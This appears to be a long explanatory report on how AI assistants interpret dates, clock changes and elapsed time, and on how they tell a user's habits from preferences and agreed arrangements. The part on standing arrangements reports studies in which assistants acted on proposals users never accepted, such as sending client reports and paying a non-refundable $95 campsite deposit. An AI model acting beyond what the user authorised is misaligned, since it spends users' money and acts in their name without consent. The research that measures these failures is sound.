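*Wednesday's Meeting Really Is on Friday* (Stickles and Lewis, 2018) combined the results of earlier studies and found that English speakers prefer Friday overall, more strongly when they hear the question than when they read it. The Newcastle administrators leaned towards Monday, so the general preference is weak evidence about a particular user. Past corrections may help less here than with "next Friday", because individual Americans don't always answer the question the same way twice. Swedes and Germans asked in their own languages are mostly consistent. If a colleague has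 sent an updated invitation with the email, the assistant can take the new date from it without interpreting "forward".

### Whose 03/04?

A user in Britain who types "Remind me on 03/04" means 3 April, while a user in the United States means 4 March. The difference comes from the date convention, not the centre, so the assistant has to work out which convention the writer follows. *Date Fragments*, a 2025 paper on how models process dates, treats both readings as correct, which is reasonable for a test question but doesn't help an assistant set a reminder.

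The region in the user's settings is good evidence for how to read a date the user types, but poor evidence for a date in an American supplier's invoice, because the supplier chose the format. Other dates in the same document may show which format it uses, since 25/04 can only put the day first. The assistant can avoid passing on the ambiguity by spelling out the month in its reply, as in "3 April".

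### Times that never happen and times that happen twice

The remaining problem is computation, because converting a clock time to a single moment can still be impossible when the date, place and words are clear. In London, the clocks will go forward from 01:00 to 02:00 on Sunday 28 March 2027, so an alarm set for 01:30 that night will have no moment at which to ring. On Sunday 31 October, the clocks will go back from 02:00 to 01:00, so 01:30 will happen twice, an hour apart, and a user who asks for a call at 01:30 could mean either moment.

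*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, a set of questions about clock changes, time zones, the international date line and similar traps. Its title refers to the minute after 1:59 a.m., which in much of the United States is 3:00 a.m. on the night the clocks go forward. Models have to give each answer in one of a few fixed forms, including two that an ordinary calendar lacks:

- ABSTAIN means that no valid time exists under the rule stated in the question.
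- Two times joined by a double bar mean that both are valid. For the London call, these would be 01:30 at one hour ahead of universal time and 01:30 at universal time itself.

The fixed forms make it possible to distinguish calendar mistakes from formatting mistakes. The researchers scored the two separately on 500 realistic questions that a model wrote and three people checked. They ran the test once with a minimal instruction and once with a reminder of the required forms and the rules for clock time.

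| Model | Valid format, without and with reminder | Correct answer, without and with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 96% and 95% | 73% and 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% and 99% | 58% and 63% |
| Phi-4 | 54% and 100% | 28% and 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% and 74% | 17% and 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% and 100% | 12% and 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% and 64% | 10% and 13% |

With the reminder, Phi-4 and Gemma wrote every answer in a valid form but still got more than half of them wrong. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, the reminder raised the share of Phi-4's answers in a valid form from 75 to 98 percent, while its accuracy fell from 41 to 36 percent. Bad formatting therefore explains only part of these models' failures. Training on 60,000 similar questions raised the accuracy of four of the open models to between 75 and 87 percent on the generated set. The three with usable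 results on both sets scored only 37 to 45 percent on the realistic one.

All of these models are small, and several are old. The researchers also tested them without a time-zone library, which an assistant would normally use instead of doing the calculation itself. The researchers used a standard library of this kind to compute the correct answers to the generated questions.

The benchmark tests ambiguity less well than its answer forms suggest. Of the 10,000 generated questions, 1,134 are about ambiguous times, but 964 of those have a stored answer with two identical times. The scoring treats such a pair as a single time, so a model can get these questions right without finding two moments. The questions also state how to handle an ambiguous time, whereas a user asking for a call at 01:30 probably hasn't noticed that 01:30 occurs twice. A phrase such as "next Monday" has only one accepted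 answer, so an answer based on the other reading would count as wrong.

### When time passes between messages

In a conversation that lasts weeks, each message has its own deictic centre. "Tonight" in a message from May and "tonight" in one from June are different evenings, even if the messages appear next to each other on the screen. An assistant therefore has to know today's date, when the user wrote each earlier message, and what may have changed in between.

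Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models consider such gaps when deciding whether to look something up again. Most people would recheck a share price if asked about it again an hour later, but nobody would recheck the radius of the Earth. Their test, TicToc, has more than 1,800 conversations in 76 situations, each in three versions with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly preferred either checking or answering directly.

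Each model's score was the average of its shares of correct decisions in the two groups. A model that always checked would get everything right in one group and nothing right in the other, for a score of 50 percent. Without the times of the messages, the 18 models scored close to that. With a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65 percent. Most just checked more often, including when there was no need. They also checked more as conversations grew longer, as if they were using the number of messages to judge how much time had passed.

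Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time made almost no difference, possibly because they seldom used the timestamps they were given. In one family of models, fewer than 4 percent of the written reasoning texts contained a timestamp. Detailed rules with examples helped a few advanced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, but not most of the others. Further training on the human judgements greatly improved the small open models that the researchers tried.

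*Before You Continue* (2026), a newer test, shows the same gap in stronger models, where the consequences can be more serious. In one example, a user is due to have a tooth out under sedation at 11:30 and may drink clear fluids only until two hours before. At 10:05 the user asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the user should have stopped drinking 35 minutes earlier.

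Thirteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 92.4 percent of direct questions about elapsed time correctly. But they detected only 30.5 percent of cases where a user was breaking a time rule without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5 detected 84.9 percent, and every other model detected less than half. Claude Opus 5 also gave more false alarms than the others, in 7 percent of harmless cases against an average of 2 percent. When the messages had no timestamps and the models should have asked how long it had been, they did so 3.7 percent of the time.

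The researchers tested every model on every version of the question for 33 of the situations. The models caught 33 percent of the violations when they had to work out the timing themselves. When the software stated the current time and how long it had been, they caught 63 percent but still missed more than a third.

#### An appointment that has already passed

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user comes back after a long break. In its main example, Mary books a medical check-up for 6 May. The assistant has noted that she must fast and bring certain documents, and that she plans to rest tonight and carry on tomorrow. On 5 June she returns to the same conversation and asks how she should plan her evening.

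The day before Mary's appointment, the assistant should help her prepare. A month afterwards, it should recognise that the date has passed and that it doesn't know whether she kept, missed or moved the appointment. The researchers kept the conversation and final question the same and changed only the date and how the model could learn it. They collected 940 responses from five models about appointments such as visa interviews and thesis defences.

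| Condition | How the model could learn the time | Responses that treated a past appointment as still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | It could call a clock tool | 73 of 124 |
| Delivered | The user's message gave the current date and time | 28 of 118 |
| Forced | The conversation already contained a reading from the clock | 32 of 124 |
| Relation | A note gave both dates and stated whether the appointment had passed | 0 of 123 |
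| User-reference | The user asked for advice as of a named date after the appointment | 0 of 69 |

Failing to check the clock explains only some of the mistakes. When the models did check it, they still treated the appointment as upcoming in 42 of 92 cases. Four of the models showed their reasoning, where they noted that the date had passed in 342 of 346 responses written after the appointment. In 116 of these, they still told the user to prepare for the appointment.

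A longer absence didn't make the mistake less common. When the conversation already included a clock reading, the models made it in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that the old notes may be part of the cause. When a model reads a note that says "rest tonight, try again tomorrow", it may take "tonight" to mean the evening on which it reads the note, not the evening on which the note was written. In one response, DeepSeek-V4-Flash observed that 6 May had passed and then told the user to copy down the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow.

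When the software saves a note, it should replace "tonight" and "tomorrow" with dates, and keep the user's words beside them in case it got the dates wrong. "On 5 May, the user planned to rest that evening" is much harder to mistake for a plan for June.

The software can also compare the dates before the model writes its answer, as in the Relation condition. That removed the error completely, whereas stating the elapsed time in *Before You Continue* did not. The reason may be that Mary's assistant received the conclusion that the appointment had passed, while the dental patient's assistant would have received only the time and still had to connect it with the rule about drinking. A note saying "The user should have stopped drinking at 09:30" would be closer to what worked for Mary, but the software can write it only if it has stored the rule in a form it can check.

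The episodes were all artificial, in Chinese, and built around the same question about the evening, so the rates may not carry over to other conversations. The rates also varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 21 of 25 cases in the Natural condition, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21, so the failure is evidently not inherent to language models.

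Even when the models were given the date relation, 102 of 189 responses used wording associated with having completed the appointment. The count includes hedged phrases, so not all of these responses assumed that the user had gone. An assistant can tell from a calendar that 6 May has passed, but it has to learn from Mary or from a later record whether she had her check-up.

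## "The usual": habits, preferences and agreed arrangements

A user who types "Order the usual" may be relying on a habit, a preference or a standing arrangement. A habit is a pattern in what they have done, and a preference is what they like or would choose. A standing arrangement is an agreement with the assistant that governs later requests within a stated or understood scope. Twenty coffee receipts show what the user has bought, but not what they want today.

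Habits, preferences and agreed arrangements often coincide. A user who likes flat whites may buy one every morning and have told the assistant to order it. But each can exist without the others. Someone may buy the same cheese sandwich every Tuesday because the shop below their evening class sells little else. Someone else may love a restaurant they can afford only once a year. And a user who has never travelled for work can agree that the assistant will always book the cheapest train, even though they dislike slow trains.

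The difference between a habit, a preference and an agreed arrangement matters most when the user hasn't asked for anything. A user who says "Order the usual" has asked for an order, so a clear habit may be enough to settle which one. But if the user says nothing at half past eight on Monday, the assistant doesn't have permission to buy a coffee just because the user usually buys one then or loves coffee. It does have permission if the user has told it, "Order my coffee at half past eight on office days", though probably not on a morning when the café has doubled its prices.

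### Twenty cups of coffee

Suppose the assistant's log lists 14 flat whites, all ordered on weekday mornings, and 6 decafs, all ordered after 3 pm. At 4 pm on a Wednesday, the user types "Order the usual." A flat white is almost certainly wrong, even though it is the most common order at 70 percent, because the user has never ordered one in the afternoon.

The answer depends on the comparison class, meaning the past orders that the assistant treats as similar to this one.

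| Comparison class | Flat whites | Decafs |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 14 | 6 |
| Weekday mornings | 14 | 0 |
| After 3 pm | 0 | 6 |
| Saturday mornings | 0 | 0 |

Six decafs out of six afternoon orders don't make decaf certain. A common correction for small samples, Laplace's rule, pretends that the log contains one more order of each drink:

P(decaf | after 3 pm) = (6 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.88

If the assistant narrowed the class to Wednesdays at 4 pm and found a single decaf order, the same rule would give only 0.67. A narrower class is more like the present case but provides less evidence, so the assistant should stop narrowing once the class separates the drinks, which the time of day already does here.

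The log doesn't show what "the usual" means on a Saturday morning. The flat white could be a morning habit or a work habit, and the 14 orders fit both explanations equally well because the user has never ordered on a morning off. The log also doesn't show who drank the coffee. If the decafs were for a colleague, the user has no usual afternoon drink.

The age of the orders further complicates the count. Suppose that after the 14 flat whites the user orders tea on four mornings in a row. Flat white still leads by 14 to 4 in a plain count. If an order loses half its weight every five working mornings, tea has 46 percent of the total weight. If it loses half every three, tea has 61 percent and becomes the usual. The log doesn't show which rate is right, because the four teas could reflect a new habit or a temporary change, such as during a sore throat. The assistant would learn more from a remark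 such as "I'm off coffee for good" than from any choice of weights.

Sometimes no past order counts as "the usual". At a café where the user has never ordered, their usual drink from the old café may carry over, but the size, extras and price may not. If the log shows 20 orders of two drinks that both contain milk, and the user gave up milk last week, none of those orders is still the usual. The assistant should then treat the candidate set as empty instead of picking the closest old order.

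When no earlier case matches, an assistant can still use a broader class of cases to make suggestions. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that compares the tasks people do themselves with the ones they hand over to it, using records from a limited number of recent days. The robot learns what those tasks demand, such as walking or lifting. If a university receptionist who usually asks for help with walking says "assist the student", the robot may suggest escorting the student to the washroom. The user then chooses the task, so a poor guess takes up only a moment of their attention.

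### A proposal the user never answered

Arrangements leave different evidence, because they depend on what the user and the assistant said to each other. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants can tell an arrangement the user accepted from one the assistant only proposed. They point out that a user's dislike of sales pitches doesn't authorise an assistant to turn them down.

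In one scenario, a friend from a painting class invites the user to an open house. The assistant says it will accept, and that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The right action depends on how the user responded to the assistant's proposal.

| What happened to the proposal | What the assistant should do about the drinks |
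|---|---|
| The user said, "Perfect, make that the default going forward" | Accept the invitation |
| The user asked how to get grass stains out of jeans | Ask the user |
| The user agreed, but only for friends from the painting class | Ask the user |
| The user agreed, then later told the assistant to ask before replying | Ask the user |
| The assistant never made the proposal | Ask the user |

Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios for ten invented people: 80 about preferences, 40 about delegated tasks and 40 about conventions. Each scenario had five versions, making 800 test instances. They placed every proposal in a history of 18 conversations spread over about two to five months. Only the user's reply to the proposal differed between the accepted and ignored versions of a scenario, so an assistant that behaved differently must have been responding to that reply.

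They gave two scores, sensitivity and selectivity. Sensitivity is the share of matched pairs in which the assistant acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one. It covers only scenarios where acceptance changes the right action. Selectivity is the share of pairs in which the assistant acted inside a limit the user had set and asked outside it. An assistant must get both halves of a pair right, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero on both.

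The researchers tested four models with the full history and with four memory systems, which save notes from conversations and supply them later.

| Model | Sensitivity, full history | Sensitivity, best memory system | Selectivity, full history | Selectivity, best memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9% | 10% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 14% | 23% | 30% | 32% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 3% | 6% | 5% | 13% |
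| DeepSeek-Flash | 7% | 23% | 43% | 38% |

These scores don't reflect a general weakness at remembering. With the same Qwen model, the memory system MemOS scored 75 percent on an existing test of updated facts, and LangMem, another such system, scored 75 percent on a test of changing preferences. But all four models are small, inexpensive versions, so the results are weaker evidence about the most capable assistants.

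In one failure, the assistant had proposed sending market reports to clients as soon as they were drafted, without approval, and the user had replied with a question about a basketball game. When the user later mentioned that a client's report was drafted, all four models sent it, even when given the whole conversation.

Showing a model an old proposal without the user's response could make it more likely to act on a proposal the user had ignored. Chen and colleagues added the text of the proposals to what the memory systems supplied, but not whether the user had accepted them. Qwen, working with a system called Mem0, then acted on 53 percent of ignored proposals, up from 26 percent. When they also supplied the user's response, the figure fell to 29 percent. In another case, three models using MemOS asked before paying a non-refundable $95 deposit on a campsite. After seeing the assistant's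 old, unanswered proposal to book such sites automatically, all three booked it.

### Where the user's answer gets lost

Software can get an order for lentil soup wrong when it writes a note, retrieves it or applies it. Chen and colleagues traced wrong actions to these steps.

| What the model worked from | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Evidence available, but the model acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
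| Full history | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% |

In the remaining cases, the model acted without usable evidence or the researchers couldn't settle the cause.

LangMem can record preferences that users never expressed. In one case, an assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem recorded that the user preferred author-read audiobooks and had chosen one. All four models followed this invented preference at the next purchase.

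A-Mem had the opposite problem. Its stored notes showed whether the user had accepted the proposal in 94 percent of matched pairs, but its searches returned that evidence in none of them. "Perfect, make that the default" shares no words with a request about birthday drinks, so a search for similar text misses it. Software could avoid this by storing the proposal and the answer as one note.

The researchers also tested two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which manage their own memories. Neither kept every ignored proposal, but they recorded 86 to 100 percent of those they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user. With Qwen as the underlying model, switching memory on raised the share of ignored proposals that the agents acted on by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis. Only 4 to 11 percent of the limited arrangements that OpenJarvis stored still included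 the limit.

This is false common ground that lasts beyond the conversation. Anyone who reads the conversation can see that the user changed the subject, but in a later session the assistant has only the note, which looks the same as one recording a real instruction.

### A ledger of what the two have agreed

Chen and colleagues built an addition to existing memory systems called the Grounding Layer, which doesn't require retraining the model. After each session, it updates a ledger of arrangements. For the birthday drinks, an entry might read:

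- Arrangement: accept invitations when the calendar is free
- Proposed by: the assistant
- Status: pending
- Scope: none stated
- Evidence: the user replied with a question about grass stains

A proposal stays pending in the ledger until the user accepts it. An entry can also be marked confirmed, scoped, revised or rejected, and it records any arrangement it replaced. Before the agent sends, buys or changes anything, the software checks the ledger for a relevant entry. It lets the agent carry out a confirmed arrangement within its scope, but blocks a pending one until the user confirms it. The software then searches the original conversation for anything the ledger missed.

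The addition raised sensitivity in all ten combinations of model and memory tested. With the full history, DeepSeek's sensitivity rose from 6 to 56 percent and Qwen's from 13 to 49 percent. With LangMem, DeepSeek's rose from 17 to 36 percent and Qwen's from 21 to 51 percent. Agents using LangMem also acted less often on proposals that the user had ignored or that didn't apply. The rate fell from 30 to 9 percent for DeepSeek and from 44 to 8 percent for Qwen.

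Some of this gain comes from the checks, which would help even without a ledger. To isolate the ledger's effect, the researchers gave agents the same rules and the same access to the original conversation, but no ledger. With MemOS, adding the ledger raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 27 to 44 percent and its selectivity from 37 to 57 percent. For Qwen, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The ledger's value therefore seems to depend on the model.

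The evidence for recording acceptance in some form is stronger. Step-by-step reasoning on the full history raised DeepSeek's sensitivity only from 6 to 16 percent. When the researchers stated whether the user had accepted each proposal, DeepSeek scored 43 percent without reasoning and 73 percent with it.

The right action is partly a matter of judgement. Human annotators agreed with the intended answer in 88 percent of cases. Most disagreements were about whether an assistant may act on an unconfirmed proposal if it says what it is assuming. Counting such actions as correct would raise the sensitivity of Hermes with Qwen from 21 to 37 percent.

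### When the user neither agrees nor objects

The histories were synthetic, and the replies in them either clearly accepted a proposal or clearly ignored it. Real users' replies are seldom that clear. Chen and colleagues examined 1,796 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and found 395 conversations, or points in conversations, where the assistant proposed how it would proceed.

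| User's response | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Carried on with the proposed activity without explicitly agreeing | 41% |
| Took no notice | 24% |
| Changed the proposal | 22% |
| Agreed explicitly | 7% |
| Rejected it | 4% |
| Agreed within a limit | 2% |

Chen and colleagues rewrote 40 scenarios to test how an assistant handles the most common response. In one, the assistant proposes registering the user for in-person sessions, and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." The user evidently wants this registration but hasn't mentioned future ones. DeepSeek acted on the proposed arrangement at a later event in 31 percent of cases, the same rate as when the user had ignored the proposal. The rate was 43 percent after explicit agreement. The researchers don't call either acting on the proposal or not acting on it correct, because such a reply can accept today's task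 without accepting a rule.

If the user carries on without objecting, that is enough to settle a name such as "the monster", but a standing permission needs better evidence. The user corrects a mistaken name, but an assistant that wrongly assumes a permission may repeatedly spend money or send messages while the user is busy elsewhere.

Agreement can also build up through practice. If the assistant suggests the same soup every office day for a month and the user approves it each time, the user may well come to expect soup without being asked. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of agreement to future work. It's impossible to tell from the log alone when a run of separate approvals has become a rule.

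### Preferences that depend on the occasion, and ones that change

The coffee log records the time of every order, but most preferences have less obvious boundaries. In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a researcher who wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one co-author and computational methods when writing with another. They tested ten models on 756 histories, each containing eight earlier conversations in which a simulated user had revealed such preferences through feedback.

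The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found 65 percent of what the user wanted, and 49 percent of its inferences were correct. Those figures rose to 85 and 70 percent when it was given only conversations from the same circumstances, so much of the difficulty was in working out which conversations were relevant. The researchers also examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86 percent applied a preference from the wrong context.

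Most models did better when a preference had changed over time than when the user held opposite preferences in different contexts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models favouring the latest conversations, which is where a changed preference appears. An assistant with the same bias would order a flat white at 4 pm because the user had one that morning. Newer models have since replaced all ten models tested, so the scores are weak evidence of current ability.

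Favouring recent statements also fails if the user never states the new preference. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct advice. She mentions the job but not the new preference. The researchers generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users and asked 4,245 questions, each with five possible replies. Where a preference had changed, one of the replies suited the old preference.

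The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 percent of the time. On average, 29 percent of the models' wrong answers suited the outdated preference. Every model exceeded the 25 percent expected if wrong answers were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Outdated preferences therefore explain a small part of the low scores. A larger part comes from how the questions were chosen, since the researchers kept only those that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

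In a follow-up with 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27 percent correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58 percent, no better than with the full history. Their scores rose by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively, when the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

Searching the history by keyword didn't help either. It found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, slightly less often than picking passages at random. Similarly, a search for a user's coffee order is unlikely to return a conversation about a heart condition.

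An assistant shouldn't assume that every event changes what people like. To set realistic rates of preference change, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named experiences they had planned, listed six preferences that each might affect, and rated those preferences before and after the experience. Of 470 events, 17.5 percent came with a large shift in two to five of the six preferences. A new job is therefore a reason to doubt an old preference, but on these figures the preference is more likely to persist.

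An assistant can also fail to keep an arrangement at all. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) separate facts about a user from memory of how one particular assistant should work with that user, such as its role, its procedures and the rules it has learned from feedback. They tested 20 models on 61,210 questions. Given the right memories, the models answered 79 to 96 percent of questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own memories, open-weight models averaged 48 percent and proprietary ones 57 percent.

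The models stored, on average, less than a fifth of what they should have, and about four in five of their deletions were wrong. They were better at storing an assistant's role and procedures than facts, and worst at storing individual events, which make up a diary. Tao and colleagues scored answers to questions, so their results don't show whether a model would act on a rule the user had never accepted.

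### What assistants on the market remember and repeat

ChatGPT's first stored memories, introduced in 2024, relied on cues such as a request to remember a trip, and they tended to go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 replacement, which reviews past chats in the background and rewrites what it has stored. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's own tests, which Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* summarises, the score for following preferences rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent in 2026, and the score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2 to 75.1 percent. Unlike a trip, a habit such as drinking coffee every morning has no set end date that software can check.

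To correct such memories, users can edit a summary of what the system remembers, see some of the sources behind a personalised answer, and select "Don't mention this again", according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The last option leaves the original source in place, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A user who has given up coffee may therefore need to delete mentions of it in several places.

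The closest thing to a standing arrangement in these products is an instruction that the user writes. Vonk (2026) reports in *Which AI assistant?* that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all offer standing instructions alongside memory. Amazon's Alexa+ can also run automations, which Bonnett (2026) describes as very simple to set up in *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On*. The user helps make the rule in both cases, whereas ChatGPT's saved memories can include details it saved without being asked as well as those the user asked it to keep. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe a separate record of which arrangements a user has accepted or where they apply.

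Shopping assistants work more directly from habits. PYMNTS's *Gopuff Adds AI Shopping Assistant That Predicts Next Grocery Order* (2026) reports on one in the delivery company Gopuff's app. Amazon's Alexa+ lets users link a Grubhub or Uber Eats account, which imports their past orders so they can reorder a meal. Android Authority's *Alexa Plus is ready for your laziest night in* (2026) dates the feature to March 2026, when it worked only on larger Echo Show screens. Users who link an account know that the assistant has their order history, so they can reasonably ask for "the usual".

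Amazon's *About Food Ordering with Alexa+* explains that a reorder can include the special requests from last time. This helps if the user always leaves out the onions, but it repeats an unwanted request if they left them out only once, for a guest. The user can review the cart before checkout, where the screen shows the delivery address and payment method. Alexa can't cancel an order once the user has placed it, so a user who notices the wrong meal afterwards has to contact the delivery company.

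## When to act, when to state an assumption and when to ask

A user who orders "the usual" has to spot any mistake before checkout. But if they have to confirm the dish, the shop, the quantity and the address every time, they might as well order without the assistant. For each request, the assistant has to judge whether it knows enough to go ahead and, if not, how to check.

### Least joint effort

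People make the same judgement when they talk, and they stop checking once they understand each other well enough for the purpose. Clark and Brennan explain how people reach that point with the principle of least collaborative effort, which they credit to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs. According to this principle, partners try to minimise their combined work from the moment one starts to say something until both accept it as understood.

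Clark and Brennan argue that speakers often can't say exactly as much as the listener needs, because they are short of time, make mistakes or don't know enough about the listener. Older accounts had made this the speaker's responsibility. In the tangram game, the director who said "the person ice skating that has two arms?" in a questioning tone couldn't tell whether this description would be enough. It was less work for the pair if he tried a rough description and let his partner ask for more.

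By this measure, typing "Text Sam" is sensible if the assistant can find the right Sam nineteen times out of twenty, because answering one short question is less work than typing a surname twenty times. By the same measure, the assistant should look for an answer before it asks, because searching a calendar takes the software a moment, while a question makes the user stop what they are doing.

### A threshold for asking

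A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best reading is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and *q* the cost to the user of a question that settles the matter. Acting at once costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and asking costs *q*. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > 1 − *q*/*L*

In the request to text Sam, the user's habits gave a probability of 0.71 that "Sam" meant Sam Ortiz. If the nuisance of one short question counts as 1 and the harm of messaging the wrong person counts as 20, the assistant needs a probability of at least 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, to send the message without asking. At 0.71, the expected harm of sending it is 0.29 × 20, or 5.8, nearly six times the nuisance of asking.

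If the assistant instead opens a draft that the user can edit before sending, the penalty for a wrong name might be only 2. The threshold then falls to 0.5, so the assistant should go ahead on the same evidence about Sam. Better evidence can also change the decision. A lunch with Sam Ortiz in the calendar raised the probability that the user means him to 0.98, which is enough to send the message. When a mistake would bother the user less than a question, as when the assistant picks a song, it should never ask.

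M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a more general version that also covers questions which settle only part of the matter:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

Asking "Which Sam?" is worth 5.8 by this formula, because it removes the whole expected loss. Asking "Do you mean the plumber?" is worth little more than 1, because it prevents a mistake only if the user means the plumber, which has a 6 percent chance. If the user says no, the assistant still can't tell whether they mean the colleague or the brother.

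The value of a question also depends on what the user wants the result for. M R and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

### What the threshold leaves out

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose the assistant gives a reading a probability of 0.96, but such readings are right only 85 percent of the time. It will send the message, with an average loss of 3, when asking would have meant a loss of 1. Developers can compare an assistant's estimates with users' corrections, but this will count unnoticed mistakes as successes.

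The burden of a question also varies. A fifth question in one morning annoys the user more than the first did, but a single answer can make many later questions unnecessary if the software stores it. The rule leaves out both effects because it covers only one request at a time.

A single average for *L* can also hide rare disasters. Telling the wrong Sam that someone is running late only causes confusion, but sending them a medical result reveals private information that can't be taken back. If one wrong message in a thousand causes a loss of 10,000, that message alone adds 10 to the average. Nobody can estimate such rare losses well, which is a good reason to require confirmation for some kinds of message, however confident the assistant is.

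Finally, a question may fail because the user is driving, or because they answer "yes" to "Your brother or Sam Ortiz?" If a question works with probability *s*, and the assistant acts on its best guess when it fails, the threshold for acting becomes 1 − *q*/(*sL*). With *s* at one half, the threshold for sending the message drops from 0.95 to 0.90. The assistant should then act at a slightly lower confidence, because asking is less likely to help. But this assumes that guessing is better than waiting, which may be false for a message that can't be unsent.

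An assistant can sometimes avoid choosing between interpretations by doing something that works for all of them. If it can't tell whether "next Friday" is the 11th or the 18th, it can hold a slot on both days and release one later.

### Four ways to respond

An assistant can act silently, state its choice as it acts, offer one candidate for the user to confirm, or ask an open question. These responses differ mainly in when the user can catch a mistake.

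| Response | Example | When the user can catch a wrong Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | "Done" | Afterwards, perhaps when Sam replies |
| Act and name the choice | "Texting Sam Ortiz" | Before sending, if the software waits and the user is looking. Otherwise just afterwards |
| Offer one candidate | "Sam Ortiz?" | Before sending, if the user reads the name before agreeing |
| Ask an open question | "Which Sam?" | Before sending, even if the assistant has never heard of the right Sam |

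Naming the choice suits the way people prefer to correct mistakes. Clark and Brennan note that speakers would rather repair their own words unprompted, partly because this takes fewer turns. A user who sees "Texting Sam Ortiz" can type "no, my brother" without first answering a question, and a user who sees the right name doesn't have to do anything.

Stating an assumption has a weakness, because the assistant has to treat silence as agreement and people in conversation usually want better evidence than that. A user who puts the phone away after typing won't complain about a wrong name because they won't see it.

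Some invented figures show where naming the choice fits. Suppose that the software waits ten seconds before sending, that the user catches a wrong name four times out of five, and that reading the notice costs 0.1. If a wrong message still costs 20, the average cost is:

(1 − *p*) × 0.2 × 20 + 0.1

Acting and stating the assumption has a lower expected loss than asking once *p* exceeds about 0.78, and a lower expected loss than acting silently until *p* reaches about 0.99. So at 0.71 the assistant should ask, and at 0.98 it should send the message and name Sam Ortiz. If the user isn't looking, they won't catch a mistake from the notice, so there is no range of *p* in which stating the assumption is the best option.

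Suggesting one candidate works well when that candidate is likely, because the user can answer with one word. If the assistant does this routinely, though, a user who has approved forty correct guesses may approve a wrong one without reading it. An open question takes longer to answer because the user has to supply the name, but it can identify someone the assistant might not have guessed, such as a new neighbour whose number is saved as "Flat 3".

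A good question also shows how much the assistant has already understood. When Barbara asked Alan "have a car?", he could tell she had followed the rest of his sentence. "Which Sam should I tell you're running late?" likewise shows the user that the assistant understood the rest of the request, while "Could you give me more details?" makes the user start again.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming RLHF*, compare possible replies by how useful they are and how much they burden the user. Their example is "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" A chatbot could ask for the user's height and favourite colour and whether they are wearing trousers, or it could ask what they are wearing and what the dress code is. Only the second reply asks for the information needed to answer. Requests like this are common, and more than 23 percent of the 600 real queries they examined were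 severely underspecified.

### How often models ask

Early chatbots seldom checked their understanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, compares models' replies with people's in the same conversations, including talks between mental health supporters and people seeking help. It counts clarification questions and two other kinds of turn that build common ground. The models' replies were on average 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain one. When models did produce one, it was often at a different point from where a person had. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), by Shaikh and others, adds a benchmark.

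*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) tested replies to questions with an ambiguous "it". A short conversation mentioned, for example, a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user then asked, "Why can it fly?" A drum can't fly, but "it" could mean either the helicopter or the owl. The test had 227 such cases, in five languages, and 52 easier ones in which only one thing fitted. A reply counted as correct if it asked for clarification, hedged while naming at least one of the things mentioned, or answered for both things that fitted.

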